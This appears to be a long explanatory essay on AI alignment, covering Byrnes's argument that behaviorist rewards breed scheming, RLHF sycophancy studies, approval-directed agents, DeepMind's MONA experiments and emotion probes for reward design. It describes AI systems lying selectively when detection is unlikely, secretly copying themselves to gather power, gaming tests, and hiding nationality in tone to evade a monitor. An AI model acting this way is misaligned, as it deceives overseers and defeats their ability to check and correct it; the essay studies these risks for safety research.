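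Even when an AI that always lies earns less than one that always admits failure, an AI that lies selectively can earn more than both. Suppose half of the AI's failures are easy to check, and the overseer catches 80% of false claims about those but only 10% of false claims about the rest. The overseer catches 45% overall, so an AI that always lies earns 0.1 on average, less than one that always admits failure. An AI that admits the easily checked failures and lies about the others earns 0.5 on average. Each punishment helps the AI learn which failures are easy to check.

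Byrnes makes the general version of this argument in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). Overseers always miss something, so they reward rule-following inconsistently. They consistently reward following the rules except when the AI can get away with breaking them, and Byrnes expects the AI to become motivated to act that way.

Developers can try to prevent this with honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave. Byrnes recommends them as a check but doubts that they change what an AI wants. He compares the AI to a prisoner who has been caught escaping several times but still wants to leave, and who will walk out if a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open. He also compares it to someone who buys a lousy scone and looks more carefully at the next one, but doesn't conclude that there are no good scones. Similarly, an AI caught by a honeypot may keep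 wanting to misbehave and check more carefully whether the next opportunity is real.

Byrnes thinks the AI would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because getting caught is directly connected to the other person's annoyance. The AI might instead learn plain honesty first if that were the simpler rule, but Byrnes replies that game-playing programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad unless the ghost has turned blue. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he adds that the rule about getting caught may be no more complicated than plain honesty, since both require a model of what the other person believes.

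He then goes much further. He expects a brain-like AGI with this kind of motivation to want to copy itself secretly onto the internet and gather money and power there, if it were sure of getting away with it. Such a "friend on the outside" would help it with almost any goal, which makes this a case of instrumental convergence. He calls an AI a schemer if it pretends to cooperate while looking for chances like this, even if it never finds one.

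The arithmetic above shows when a reward favours a false report, but not whether an AI that files false reports would also want to take over a country. A critic in the comments pointed out that training rewards only results that come within a limited time, so a power grab that takes years would bring no reward. Byrnes answered that this limit would not apply to an AGI that can imagine distant consequences and find them attractive. He gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan.

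*The behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives another reason for caution. Behaviour that training rewards can come from very different motivations, including a desire for reward itself, an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and a collection of habits tied to particular situations. If an AI always admits its failures, an overseer can't tell from that record alone whether it is honest or just afraid of being found out.

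### Correcting an AI's desires too much or too little

An AI's makers could stop training its desires before it learns the flaws in its reward. Byrnes calls this training of desires "sculpting." A brain-like AGI would have one learning algorithm for its beliefs and another for its desires, so in principle programmers could turn off the second and let the AGI keep learning about the world.

Leaving the reward on leads to over-sculpting, where the AGI's desires match the reward function ever more closely, including its mistakes. If the reward depends on human feedback, the AGI could get more of it by kidnapping the raters' families. In the case of the false reports, over-sculpting would mean correcting the AI long enough for it to discover which failures the overseer can't check.

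Turning off the reward leads to under-sculpting, where the AGI keeps whatever desires it has at that moment, which may depend on accidents such as the order in which it met different situations. An AGI could also freeze its own desires by avoiding experiences that would change them, as people do when they refuse to try an addictive drug. Its makers would want this only if they liked the desires it already had.

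Byrnes considers this dependence on accidents a minor problem and worries more about how the desires would extend to new situations. Concepts such as helpfulness are bundles of associations that usually occur together but may not in an unfamiliar case. For example, it is unclear whether talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith would be helpful. A person facing such a question would think it over and notice how each answer felt, and the brain's reward function would keep supplying those feelings. An AGI that no longer learned from its reward function would have no similar feedback to guide it. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing.

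Early stopping, the usual remedy in machine learning, relies on a program learning the intended pattern before it learns the quirks of its training data. If Byrnes is right that the program learns "don't get caught" first, there is no good time to stop training.

He offers no solution, but thinks human social instincts avoid part of the problem by learning only at certain times. On his account, the predictor behind the person flag doesn't learn while the other person is absent, so people who get away with wronging an absent friend can keep feeling bad about it.

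One reader was more hopeful about under-sculpting. He pointed out that Claude, Anthropic's language model, can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. He also argued that people learn much of their morality from culture, since for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even among those who saw the suffering every day. Byrnes partly anticipates the first point in his essay, where he writes that questions about strange futures are not really new to a language model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

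### How people train chatbots on ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces the button with a program that predicts what people will approve of. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to give every answer a score. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

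Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance. Developers then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning, with these scores as its reward. They usually add a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those the raters compared.

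Some researchers would extend the idea to much more independent agents. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) discusses a proposal by David Silver and Rich Sutton in which users report how satisfied they are and the agent's reward function adapts to their reports. Byrnes thinks the plan won't work, because the agent could also raise its reward by forcing people to give good feedback.

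An AI trained on human approval can learn to mislead the people rating it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how about 900 human comparisons were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. In its description of the method, OpenAI, which did the work with DeepMind, also reported an early case of misleading the raters. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping the object.

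The method has clear benefits for language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred answers from a model trained this way over answers from GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, models trained this way made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

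### Flattery and misled raters

Sycophancy means telling people what pleases them instead of what is true or useful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots for it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In one test, the user said they didn't think the chatbot's answer was right and asked if it was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

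The same study looked for a cause in the ratings and found that whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose. But ratings can't be the whole explanation. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that large models repeated users' opinions back to them even before any training on ratings, and that RLHF didn't remove the behavior.

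Flattery is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it, but raters miss other errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied such errors in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on questions about long texts and on programming problems, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. RLHF made the models better at convincing people, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. In terms of the worked example, the chance of discovery fell, even though the researchers had not asked the models to deceive anyone.

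This experiment is the closest of these to Byrnes's argument, and it supports the first part, that training on approval can make errors harder to see. It doesn't show intent to mislead, since answers can become more persuasive without any plan behind them. The time limit matters too, because people would presumably have accepted fewer wrong answers if they'd had an afternoon to check each one.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It released an update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained about extravagant flattery. The company later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that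 the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the formal evaluations and trials with users looked good.

People may keep giving high ratings to sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared how 11 models and people responded to users who described something they had done. The models endorsed the users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, discussing a personal conflict with a sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. Participants also rated the sycophantic model's answers as better and trusted it more. A developer who trained on those ratings would be rewarding the model for answers that make people less willing to resolve their conflicts.

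### Can better raters fix it?

Defenders of RLHF can reply that chatbots trained this way are mostly useful and honest, and that developers can correct sycophancy once they measure it. In support of the second claim, OpenAI reported in August 2025 that the share of sycophantic replies on a targeted test had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5. But the company was grading its own product, and the test covered flattery that its designers knew how to recognise.

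Byrnes agrees that today's RLHF does not produce chatbots that want to launch coups. He thinks their abilities come mostly from imitation, and that RLHF mainly makes their answers more polite and relevant. Training a weak learning algorithm too hard on a flawed reward produces harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" over and over, so developers limit how far training can change the model. He argues that the same limit would stop a brain-like AGI from learning to do anything impressive.

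He worries more about reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Models trained this way have often lied and cheated, and he expects more of this training to weaken the good behaviour they learned from human text. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also says that signs of motivations resembling a desire for reward are starting to appear. Whether this cheating leads to broader misconduct is a separate question. Another proposal is to judge an AI's plans instead of its results, which would reduce the incentive to fake results.

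Byrnes doesn't think commercial pressure will solve the problem either. Companies have good reason to train away lies that customers notice, and he accepts that they know how. But he thinks they could keep making money from a scheming AI until it turned on them.

AI systems could also help the raters. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to criticise computer code. For code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did. It sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it did so less often than the model alone.

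Byrnes's first objection to relying on AI helpers was that they would never be perfect, and would be scheming themselves if nobody had solved the original problem. The critic in his comments replied that the helpers only need to be good enough that the AI in training can't systematically exploit them. A trustworthy person could oversee the first AI, which could help oversee a slightly more capable one, and so on. The critic also accused Byrnes of treating hostile AI as flawless and helpful AI as full of weaknesses.

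Byrnes called part of this a valid counterargument and revised the essay. He now grants that AI helpers might keep a similarly capable AI from drifting too far towards scheming, but still thinks that any rule-breaking they miss would teach it to want more. He compares this to a child who enjoys the view from a climbing frame and decides he wants to go to outer space. Adults can easily keep the child out of a rocket, but they would have to keep him off every hill and tree to stop him wanting to go.

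The critic's standard is more practical because developers can test it. In the worked example, if helpers raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 50%, lying would be a losing strategy on average. They would also have to keep that chance above 40% for each kind of failure the AI can tell apart, even as the AI gets better at hiding its failures.

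## Can an AI be guided by approval of its plans rather than of its results?

In the example of the false report, the overseer judged the AI after reading what it had written, so the AI could get more reward by controlling what the overseer believed. Paul Christiano suggested a way to avoid this in *Approval directed agents* (2014). Before acting, the AI would predict how its overseer would judge each possible action, then take the one it expected the overseer to approve of most. Byrnes now argues that people who act out of pride do something similar.

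### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano calls the AI Arthur and the overseer Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he thought about it at length. It then follows a simple rule:

chosen action = the action a that maximises E[Hugh's rating of a]

Here E means the average over everything Arthur is unsure about. Hugh seldom rates anything himself. Arthur only predicts the rating Hugh would give, so one Hugh can oversee many copies of Arthur. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would rate an action after hours of thought and with a team of assistants, which would be impractical for every real decision.

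In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Arthur makes a move only when it looks good to both of them, so the weaker player's judgment limits how well Arthur can play. Christiano hoped to raise that limit in two ways. Hugh could judge much smaller steps, such as which line of play to examine next, and billions of well-judged steps might add up to a better player than Hugh. Arthur could also help Hugh become a better overseer, or oversee a more capable successor.

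Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and it believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to penalize needless caution slightly and a collapse very heavily. If Hugh gave any detour 0.995, Arthur would take the detour, since crossing would still have an expected rating of only 0.99.

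Christiano's main argument for the scheme is that mistakes in it should be mild. If Hugh is bored and rates carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless worker, and Hugh will soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, however, would have a reason to hide it. *Act based agents*, another of Christiano's essays, compares the right understanding of human wishes to the centre of a wide crater. An AI anywhere in the crater knows that its user doesn't want it to kill them and asks when in doubt, so people can correct its remaining misunderstandings.

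This assumes that Arthur also works as described internally, which Christiano considered the most important open question. Predicting Hugh is difficult, and Arthur might develop goals of its own to do it well. Christiano answered that Hugh's approval could also guide Arthur's internal steps, including which calculation to do next. An agent that merely maximised Hugh's ratings might find actions that he overrates because he misunderstands them. If his approval also guided its internal steps, it wouldn't exploit his errors that way, because he wouldn't approve of its reasons for choosing those actions.

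Christiano was less hopeful about producing an approval-directed agent by searching blindly among programs for one that scores well. Evolution selected people for having offspring, but people don't reliably try to have as many as possible. Modern training is more like this kind of search than like writing Arthur's rule by hand. Christiano later decided that it could probably produce approval-directed agents, but still treated the problem as a research priority.

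### Judging a plan before or after it works

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, compared Christiano's idea with an older trick in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). The older trick concerns agents with a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. Imagine an AI whose function counts the patients it has cured. One of its options is to edit the function so that it always returns a million. Let U_now be the function as it stands, and U_after the function that would exist once the AI had carried out its plan. The AI could follow either of these rules:

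maximise U_after(outcome) → the AI edits the function

maximise U_now(outcome) → the AI leaves the function alone

The edit scores a million under U_after, compared with 100 for curing 100 patients, but it scores 0 under U_now because it cures nobody. Wireheading is when an agent takes control of its own source of reward, and Demski calls this version the easy problem of wireheading. This problem goes away if the AI judges every plan by its current function.

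His hard problem of wireheading arises when the score depends on what a person likes. Let H_now be the person's present verdict, and H_after their verdict once the plan has done its work on them:

maximise H_after(outcome) → the AI manipulates the person

maximise H_now(plan) → manipulation scores badly

Demski describes an approval-directed agent as one that seeks approval for individual actions, without planning to maximise approval overall. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Byrnes distinguishes between approval of a plan now and approval of its results later. Hugh, the person whose approval the agent seeks, would be horrified now by a plan to brainwash him, even though he would be delighted with it once brainwashed.

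Under H_after, the AI gains by making the false report whenever the overseer is unlikely to find out. Under H_now, the judge considers the plan "tell the overseer that the task succeeded, although it failed" and gives it, say, −1. That score doesn't depend on the chance of discovery, so the AI gains nothing by becoming a better liar.

But the judge has to see the words "although it failed", because a judge who sees only the text of the report knows no more than the overseer who reads it afterwards. So this kind of approval needs access to what the AI believes and intends, which makes it non-behaviorist in Byrnes's sense.

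### Who would do the judging?

A real person couldn't evaluate every plan an AI considers. Byrnes estimates that a person on an ordinary day considers several plans every second. An AGI doing a useful amount of work would consider billions or trillions, all expressed in a world model that people can't read. So the AI would need a learned stand-in for Hugh, and Demski asks how anyone could trust it.

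Another example in his essay shows how a learned judge can go wrong. People label recorded scenes to teach an AI what counts as building a bridge. The AI might learn the concept they had in mind, or it might learn "scenes that people labelled as bridge-building in these recordings". The second concept fits the recordings at least as well as the first, and more examples can't rule it out, because people have to label those too. Similarly, a stand-in for Hugh could learn to predict the ratings he gave, including his errors, when its makers wanted it to learn what he cares about.

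Demski suggests asking people to judge the AI's ideas directly, for example with made-up scenes from a world where nobody is labelling anything. The two concepts of bridge-building would then give different answers. This would require the AI to explain its concepts in terms people understand, which he regards as a large problem of its own.

Demski's other difficulty is competition, since an AI that plans ahead for results has obvious advantages over one that seeks approval step by step. Byrnes makes this more specific with the example of an AI that is inventing new nanotechnology and might have to decide whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. A faithful copy of Hugh's judgement wouldn't help it decide, because Hugh has no idea what the phrase means.

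Christiano accepted that agents of this kind have only as much foresight as their users. He hoped that people could avoid falling too far behind their AI systems by using other AI systems as advisers. He thought it would be fine if a person needed a few days to evaluate a decision an AI had made in seconds. Byrnes has never believed that the algorithms Christiano developed for this purpose would work very well. A commenter on his essay was more optimistic. The commenter argued that an AI must have built any new concept out of older ones, so developers could reward it for explaining the concept until the simulated human understood it.

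### An experiment with short-sighted agents

Google DeepMind has tested a related idea. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained agents by a method they call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. MONA stops the training from passing reward back from later steps to earlier ones. In situation s, it trains the agent to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

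where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. In the learning rule that moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′), this amounts to setting γ to 0 and letting the overseer supply the foresight.

MONA targets reward hacks that take several steps, none of which would earn a reward alone. For example, an AI might switch off a log on Monday so that nobody can check its false report on Friday. MONA doesn't use Friday's reward to reinforce Monday's action. The AI could still learn to lie on Friday, though, because a persuasive report is a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent single-step hacks, including sycophancy.

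They tried the method in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem, then wrote code to solve it. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The model earned reward for code that passed those tests.

After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was writing one easy test and repeating it ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that did sort the list. It earned less training reward, but its solutions did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, because otherwise it would have had almost nothing to learn.

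The second setting involved loan applications. The model summarised an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that the rewarded answer was always "accept" for Welsh applicants and "reject" for English ones. Whether the applicant earned more than they spent predicted the answer only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

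0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The agent with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality almost never detected one. The agent had hidden the information in its tone. It described a Welsh teacher as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it warned that her income left very little to spare. The MONA agent scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

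The researchers also accidentally ran a version that rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid the information, perhaps because earlier safety training had made it less likely to bring the subject up. So the penalty doesn't explain the hiding, and a developer could end up with a secretive agent without penalizing openness.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a simple game on a four-by-four grid. An agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The researchers wanted the agent to deliver one box. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in. An agent that looked only one step ahead, and was trained with approval based on a program that already played as intended, delivered one box and stopped. Random errors in the approval made the agent less competent,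 though the researchers could still find a planning distance at which it completed the task without cheating.

They also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the game could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

In the two language tasks, both kinds of training used the same rewards, so the improvement came from no longer crediting earlier actions for later rewards. The approval was minimal, since a model scored the tests for correctness or the summary for mentions of nationality, and no human rated anything. These results are therefore better evidence for short-sighted training than for a rich form of approval. Short-sightedness prevented the cheating, but the agent needed approval to be useful. When the researchers removed approval altogether in the camera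 game, the agent had to look further ahead before it could do the task at all.

### When approval follows results

Another DeepMind experiment bears more directly on the difference between plans and results. Farquhar and colleagues changed the source of approval in the loan task. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent learned to sway the copy with the tone of its summaries, and nationality began to affect the decisions again.

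A cleverer overseer could cause the same problem. Suppose the overseer sets up a prediction market where traders bet on how much reward a summary will lead to. The traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly forecast a high reward, and bid the price up. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing about the trick. To avoid this, the overseer has to judge whether the plan itself seems good instead of relying on a forecast of its reward.

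A MONA agent won't learn plans that are good for reasons its overseer can't see. The usual example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never have learned the move, because no overseer would have approved it. The method can still go beyond imitation. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next position, the trained agent will, in theory, do at least as well as the expert. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still catch most reward hacking by watching for it. They meant it for AI whose reward hacking people can no longer detect.

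MONA also doesn't guarantee good behavior. An agent might carry out the first half of a trick because that half happens to look good by itself. A model might also have picked up a motive elsewhere in its training and pursue it even though MONA doesn't reward it.

In a small follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested approval from a learned judge. Heath started from data that DeepMind had released. Ordinary training of a neural network had led to cheating in 91.5% of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA with ideal approval had led to cheating in 0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath then trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval.

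The best agent trained this way never cheated in the sixteen-square game, but it did what it was supposed to do in only 11.9% of games. Heath attributes the poor result to too little training, since his runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that rarely does what it should has had little chance to discover how to cheat, so Demski's worry about the learned stand-in remains almost untested.

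### Pride as a judge of plans

In the same March 2026 essay, Byrnes illustrates his claim about pride with a man called Alex, who takes pride in being honest. Byrnes says this pride stems in some way from a person whom Alex greatly admires and who thinks honesty is important. He calls this person Hugh, after Christiano's overseer.

Alex would love Hugh to see him as honest, and a clever deception could achieve that. If it worked, the future Hugh would be impressed. But when Alex considers the deception, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so on Byrnes's account the plan feels bad while Alex is still deciding. The imagined Hugh replaces H_now. An employee who could hide a botched job is in the same position if the mere idea of hiding it makes her ashamed, even when she is unlikely to be caught.

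Hugh need not exist, since people also admire cartoon characters. Alex weighs imagined disapproval against other considerations, which Byrnes admits may outweigh it. Arthur, by contrast, considers only Hugh's predicted rating.

Byrnes argues that people also provide an example of the easier trick, since many would refuse to wirehead, much as they refuse addictive drugs. He concludes from the two cases that both tricks are compatible with powerful general intelligence. The cases don't establish whether pride would hold back an AI far more capable than people.

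Alex might have a more ordinary reason to be honest. One commenter pointed out that Hugh would turn against him if the truth came out, and wondered whether approval reward is really a stand-in for long-term cooperation. If so, Alex's decision would depend partly on the chance of being discovered. We could distinguish the two motives by looking at cases where Alex is sure he'll get away with lying. Byrnes says that some people do stick to their self-image in such cases, and sometimes even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. His claim rests on general observation, and at most it shows that the motive exists, not how strong it usually is.

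### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, doubted in the comments that pride avoids Demski's two difficulties. He first argued that very clever people such as John von Neumann and Terence Tao go into mathematics, where checking a proof is easier than finding one, and that few choose philosophy or long-term strategy, where even finished work is hard to assess. If people who depend on approval have the same weakness as approval-directed AI, Dai argued, they aren't proof that it can be cured.

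Byrnes agreed that clever people tend to prefer fields that reward merit, which are often fields where quality is easy to see. But he thinks mathematicians also simply enjoy mathematics. At about eight, one of his sons would interrupt a dinner conversation about politics to share something he had just realised about perfect squares.

His more important reply was that an imagined admirer doesn't supervise the work. A string theorist might try to behave in ways Jesus would approve of, which might affect how she treats colleagues or reports her results, but Jesus never evaluated string theory.

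This suggests a way to ease Demski's second difficulty. The person pursuing an idea could rely on curiosity and ambition to judge whether it is good, and on pride to judge their own conduct. The imagined Hugh wouldn't need to understand flux resonances to object to faking data about them. He would be less useful if the experiment itself were dangerous, because someone would first have to translate the physics into terms he could react to, such as "this might poison the town". An AI would have to do that translation itself.

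Dai's other objection was that imagined approval could drift away from what is actually good, and he asked what would correct it. He couldn't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy who works mainly for the imagined approval of fictional or historical figures. As far as he could tell, people in those fields want the approval of others who are alive.

Byrnes answered that he had no plan for aligning AI and wasn't proposing to copy this motive directly. He studies people the way the Wright brothers studied soaring birds before building a plane that didn't look like one. For that purpose, what most people mainly do matters little. If a few people are sometimes motivated by an imagined admirer's approval, brains can produce this motive, and he can try to find out how.

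That is a fair defence of studying pride, but it doesn't answer the question about correction. That question is hard because the lack of feedback also protects the imagined judge. Alex can't win over the imagined Hugh by fooling the real one, since the real Hugh's later opinion doesn't count. If Alex kept updating the imagined Hugh to match the real Hugh's reactions, he would correct some of his mistakes about him, but he could also influence his own judge by telling the real Hugh a flattering story and coming away imagining a more lenient man. Anyone building such a system would have to decide when a real person's reactions may change the imagined one.

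## What would a programmer have to build?

An AI's programmers would have to write code that turns a thought about Hugh into a reward, which people who work for an imagined admirer never had to do. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* sets out what that code would need. Byrnes assumes that someone has already built a brain-like AGI that lies and cheats whenever doing so benefits it, that rival groups are at most a year or two behind, and that the AGI's programmers ask him what to put in the reward function.

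He lists three ingredients. The AI needs concepts of human emotions that the reward function can recognise. It has to use those concepts when it notices or thinks about people. And the resulting thoughts have to trigger reward. A simplified version in code would add the person flag to the toy formula for the human circuit:

reward = person flag × arousal × friend setting × feeling attributed to the other person

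The flag is 1 while the AI is thinking about a person and 0 otherwise. Programmers could always keep the friend setting above zero, so the AI would never get a reward for spite or picking fights. The multiplication is easy to program, but the formula depends on what the AI is thinking, and a program that learns its concepts from scratch stores its thoughts as long lists of unlabeled numbers.

### Finding a feeling among unlabelled numbers

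Byrnes considers three ways to supply the concepts of emotion. One is to give the AI emotions of its own and copy the brain's method. If programmers wrote a stress signal into the AI, their code could always check whether the signal was on. The code could then learn which pattern in the AI's thoughts goes with stress, and look for the same pattern when the AI thinks about Zoe.

A programmer would first have to write code for the emotions. Nobody has a full working model of human emotions and moods, and Byrnes doesn't know how to get one soon. He thinks researchers might get one from a complete map of the connections in a human brain, but interpreting the map would take a huge amount of work. He can't tell whether the fragments researchers already have would be enough.

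Leaving an emotion out could also cause trouble, because an AI that reads people's feelings through its own might misread any feeling it lacks. Byrnes would like to build an AI without spite, but he concedes that it might need a very small amount, perhaps only during training.

Another way is to use interpretability, which means working out what a model's internal states represent. The AI would watch a lot of video of people. It would form concepts of emotions because they help to predict what people do next, and the programmers would find those concepts and label them. The AI would not have to feel anything itself. Byrnes leans towards this approach, although it raises a dilemma about whether the labels should ever change.

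The remaining way is to write the concepts by hand, much as many evolutionary psychologists think the genome specifies them. Byrnes suspects this idea doesn't make sense. A programmer could easily put "contempt" on a list, but the concept is useless without its links to a curled lip, a certain tone of voice and many situations, and the AI would have to learn those links anyway.

### Emotion concepts in language models

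The interpretability approach has the most evidence, because researchers can already find emotion concepts in language models. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 480 short descriptions of everyday events that contained no emotion words. They told a small open model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, to respond to each event with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. For each event, they recorded the model's internal state under each of the six instructions and subtracted the average of the six, which removed most of what the event contributed. They then averaged the remainders for each emotion over all the events to get one direction per emotion.

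To test a direction, they dropped the instruction and added the direction to the model's internal state h while it processed a new event:

h → h + 8 × (typical size of the numbers in h) × direction

The model's response then expressed the intended emotion 91.22% of the time. Adjusting the neurons and attention heads that produce each emotion raised this to 99.65%. Simply telling the model which emotion to express worked 98.96% of the time. Another language model judged the responses, and the researchers checked its judgments by hand. Turning off the two to four most important neurons in each layer weakened an emotion sharply, and turning off up to 128 weakened it only a little more.

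A reward function would have to detect an emotion in the model's internal state instead of inserting one. The simplest detector, called a linear probe, multiplies each number in that state by a weight and adds up the results. If the state were only three numbers, 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4, and the weights were 0, 0.8 and −0.6, the score would be 0.96. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes reliably tell pairs of emotions apart, but that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee that pushing the model in the same direction will change what it writes. This limitation matters less for a reward function, which only has to detect the emotion.

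*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that probes trained on one set of texts also worked well on others. The emotional patterns were more distorted on nineteenth-century German plays and on Hindi, but the probes still did better than chance. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) instead used a second network to split the model's internal state into separate features, and picked out those that match human emotions. It steered the model with these features, but used a separate set for each language.

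The reward also has to vary in size, since mild approval should count for less than delight. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) aims to control how intense an emotion is, and rates several earlier methods as offering partial control or none. It also trains simple classifiers on a model's internal states to predict depression in social media users from one or several of their posts. These classifiers are closer to what approval reward needs than making a model write angrily, because they predict what another person feels.

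### Whose feeling is it?

The results on LLaMA concern the emotion in the model's own response. Approval reward needs to detect that Zoe is pleased with the AI, which is much more specific. A detector of happiness alone would also respond when the AI read a cheerful novel. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out more generally that the fear a model represents may belong to someone else, such as a character in a story or the person it is talking to. Wang and colleagues also tested only six emotions, which didn't include admiration or contempt.

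Larger models have a richer set of emotion concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported 171 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, including curiosity, frustration and desperation, and changed the model's behaviour by manipulating them. They concluded that the model has "functional emotions", meaning states that work like emotions whether or not it is conscious of them. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes part of this. It finds that Claude's emotion concepts influence its output but do not reorganise attention, change the speed of decisions or alter motivation, as emotions do in animals.

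*Functional Emotion Without Character* adds a simpler explanation for the findings. Human writing contains the relations between fear, anger and shame, so a model trained to predict that writing could learn them without having any emotions of its own. Manipulating these concepts in the model changes its output, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because a model that uses a concept to predict text will write differently when the concept is changed. Better evidence would be states that change with what has happened to the system itself and how well it is doing.

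This dispute matters a great deal for anyone who wants to give an AI emotions and copy the brain, but much less for the interpretability approach, which only needs the AI to have concepts of what people feel. There is good evidence that AIs have these concepts, at least when they process ordinary text. But a probe's high accuracy on ordinary text is weak evidence of how it would perform once an AI's reward depended on the probe's output.

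### Getting the AI to think about people

A concept of Zoe's pleasure is no use unless the AI applies it to Zoe. Byrnes can think of only one plausible way to do this, which is to follow the brain closely. Programmers could switch on the person flag with detectors for human faces and speech, which conventional machine learning can already provide. The code would then arrange moments when the AI is definitely attending to a person and to what that person feels. Byrnes would tune the detectors to people and not animals, a choice that affects which beings the AI ends up caring about.

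A face detector has no face to detect when the AI is reading an email or planning alone. To produce anything like pride, the flag would also have to turn on when the AI merely thinks of someone. In Byrnes's account of the brain, a short-term predictor learns to do this, so the AI would presumably need one too.

The AI might also find it rewarding to ignore people who are unhappy with it. People often shut out someone whose suffering is unpleasant to think about, partly, according to Byrnes, because doing so feels better. An AI that lost reward whenever it thought about a disappointed user would have the same reason to think about something else. Byrnes suggests adding a small reward for paying any attention to people, which he believes humans have. The programmer would have to set its size carefully, because the AI would still avoid unhappy people if the reward were too small and might pester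 them if it were too large.

### Whose approval?

Watching video could give an AI sympathy reward, but not approval reward, because the people on the screen aren't thinking about the AI. For approval reward, Byrnes tentatively suggests conversation instead, and he has no other plan. Someone would ask the AI to solve a problem and say "great!" when it did.

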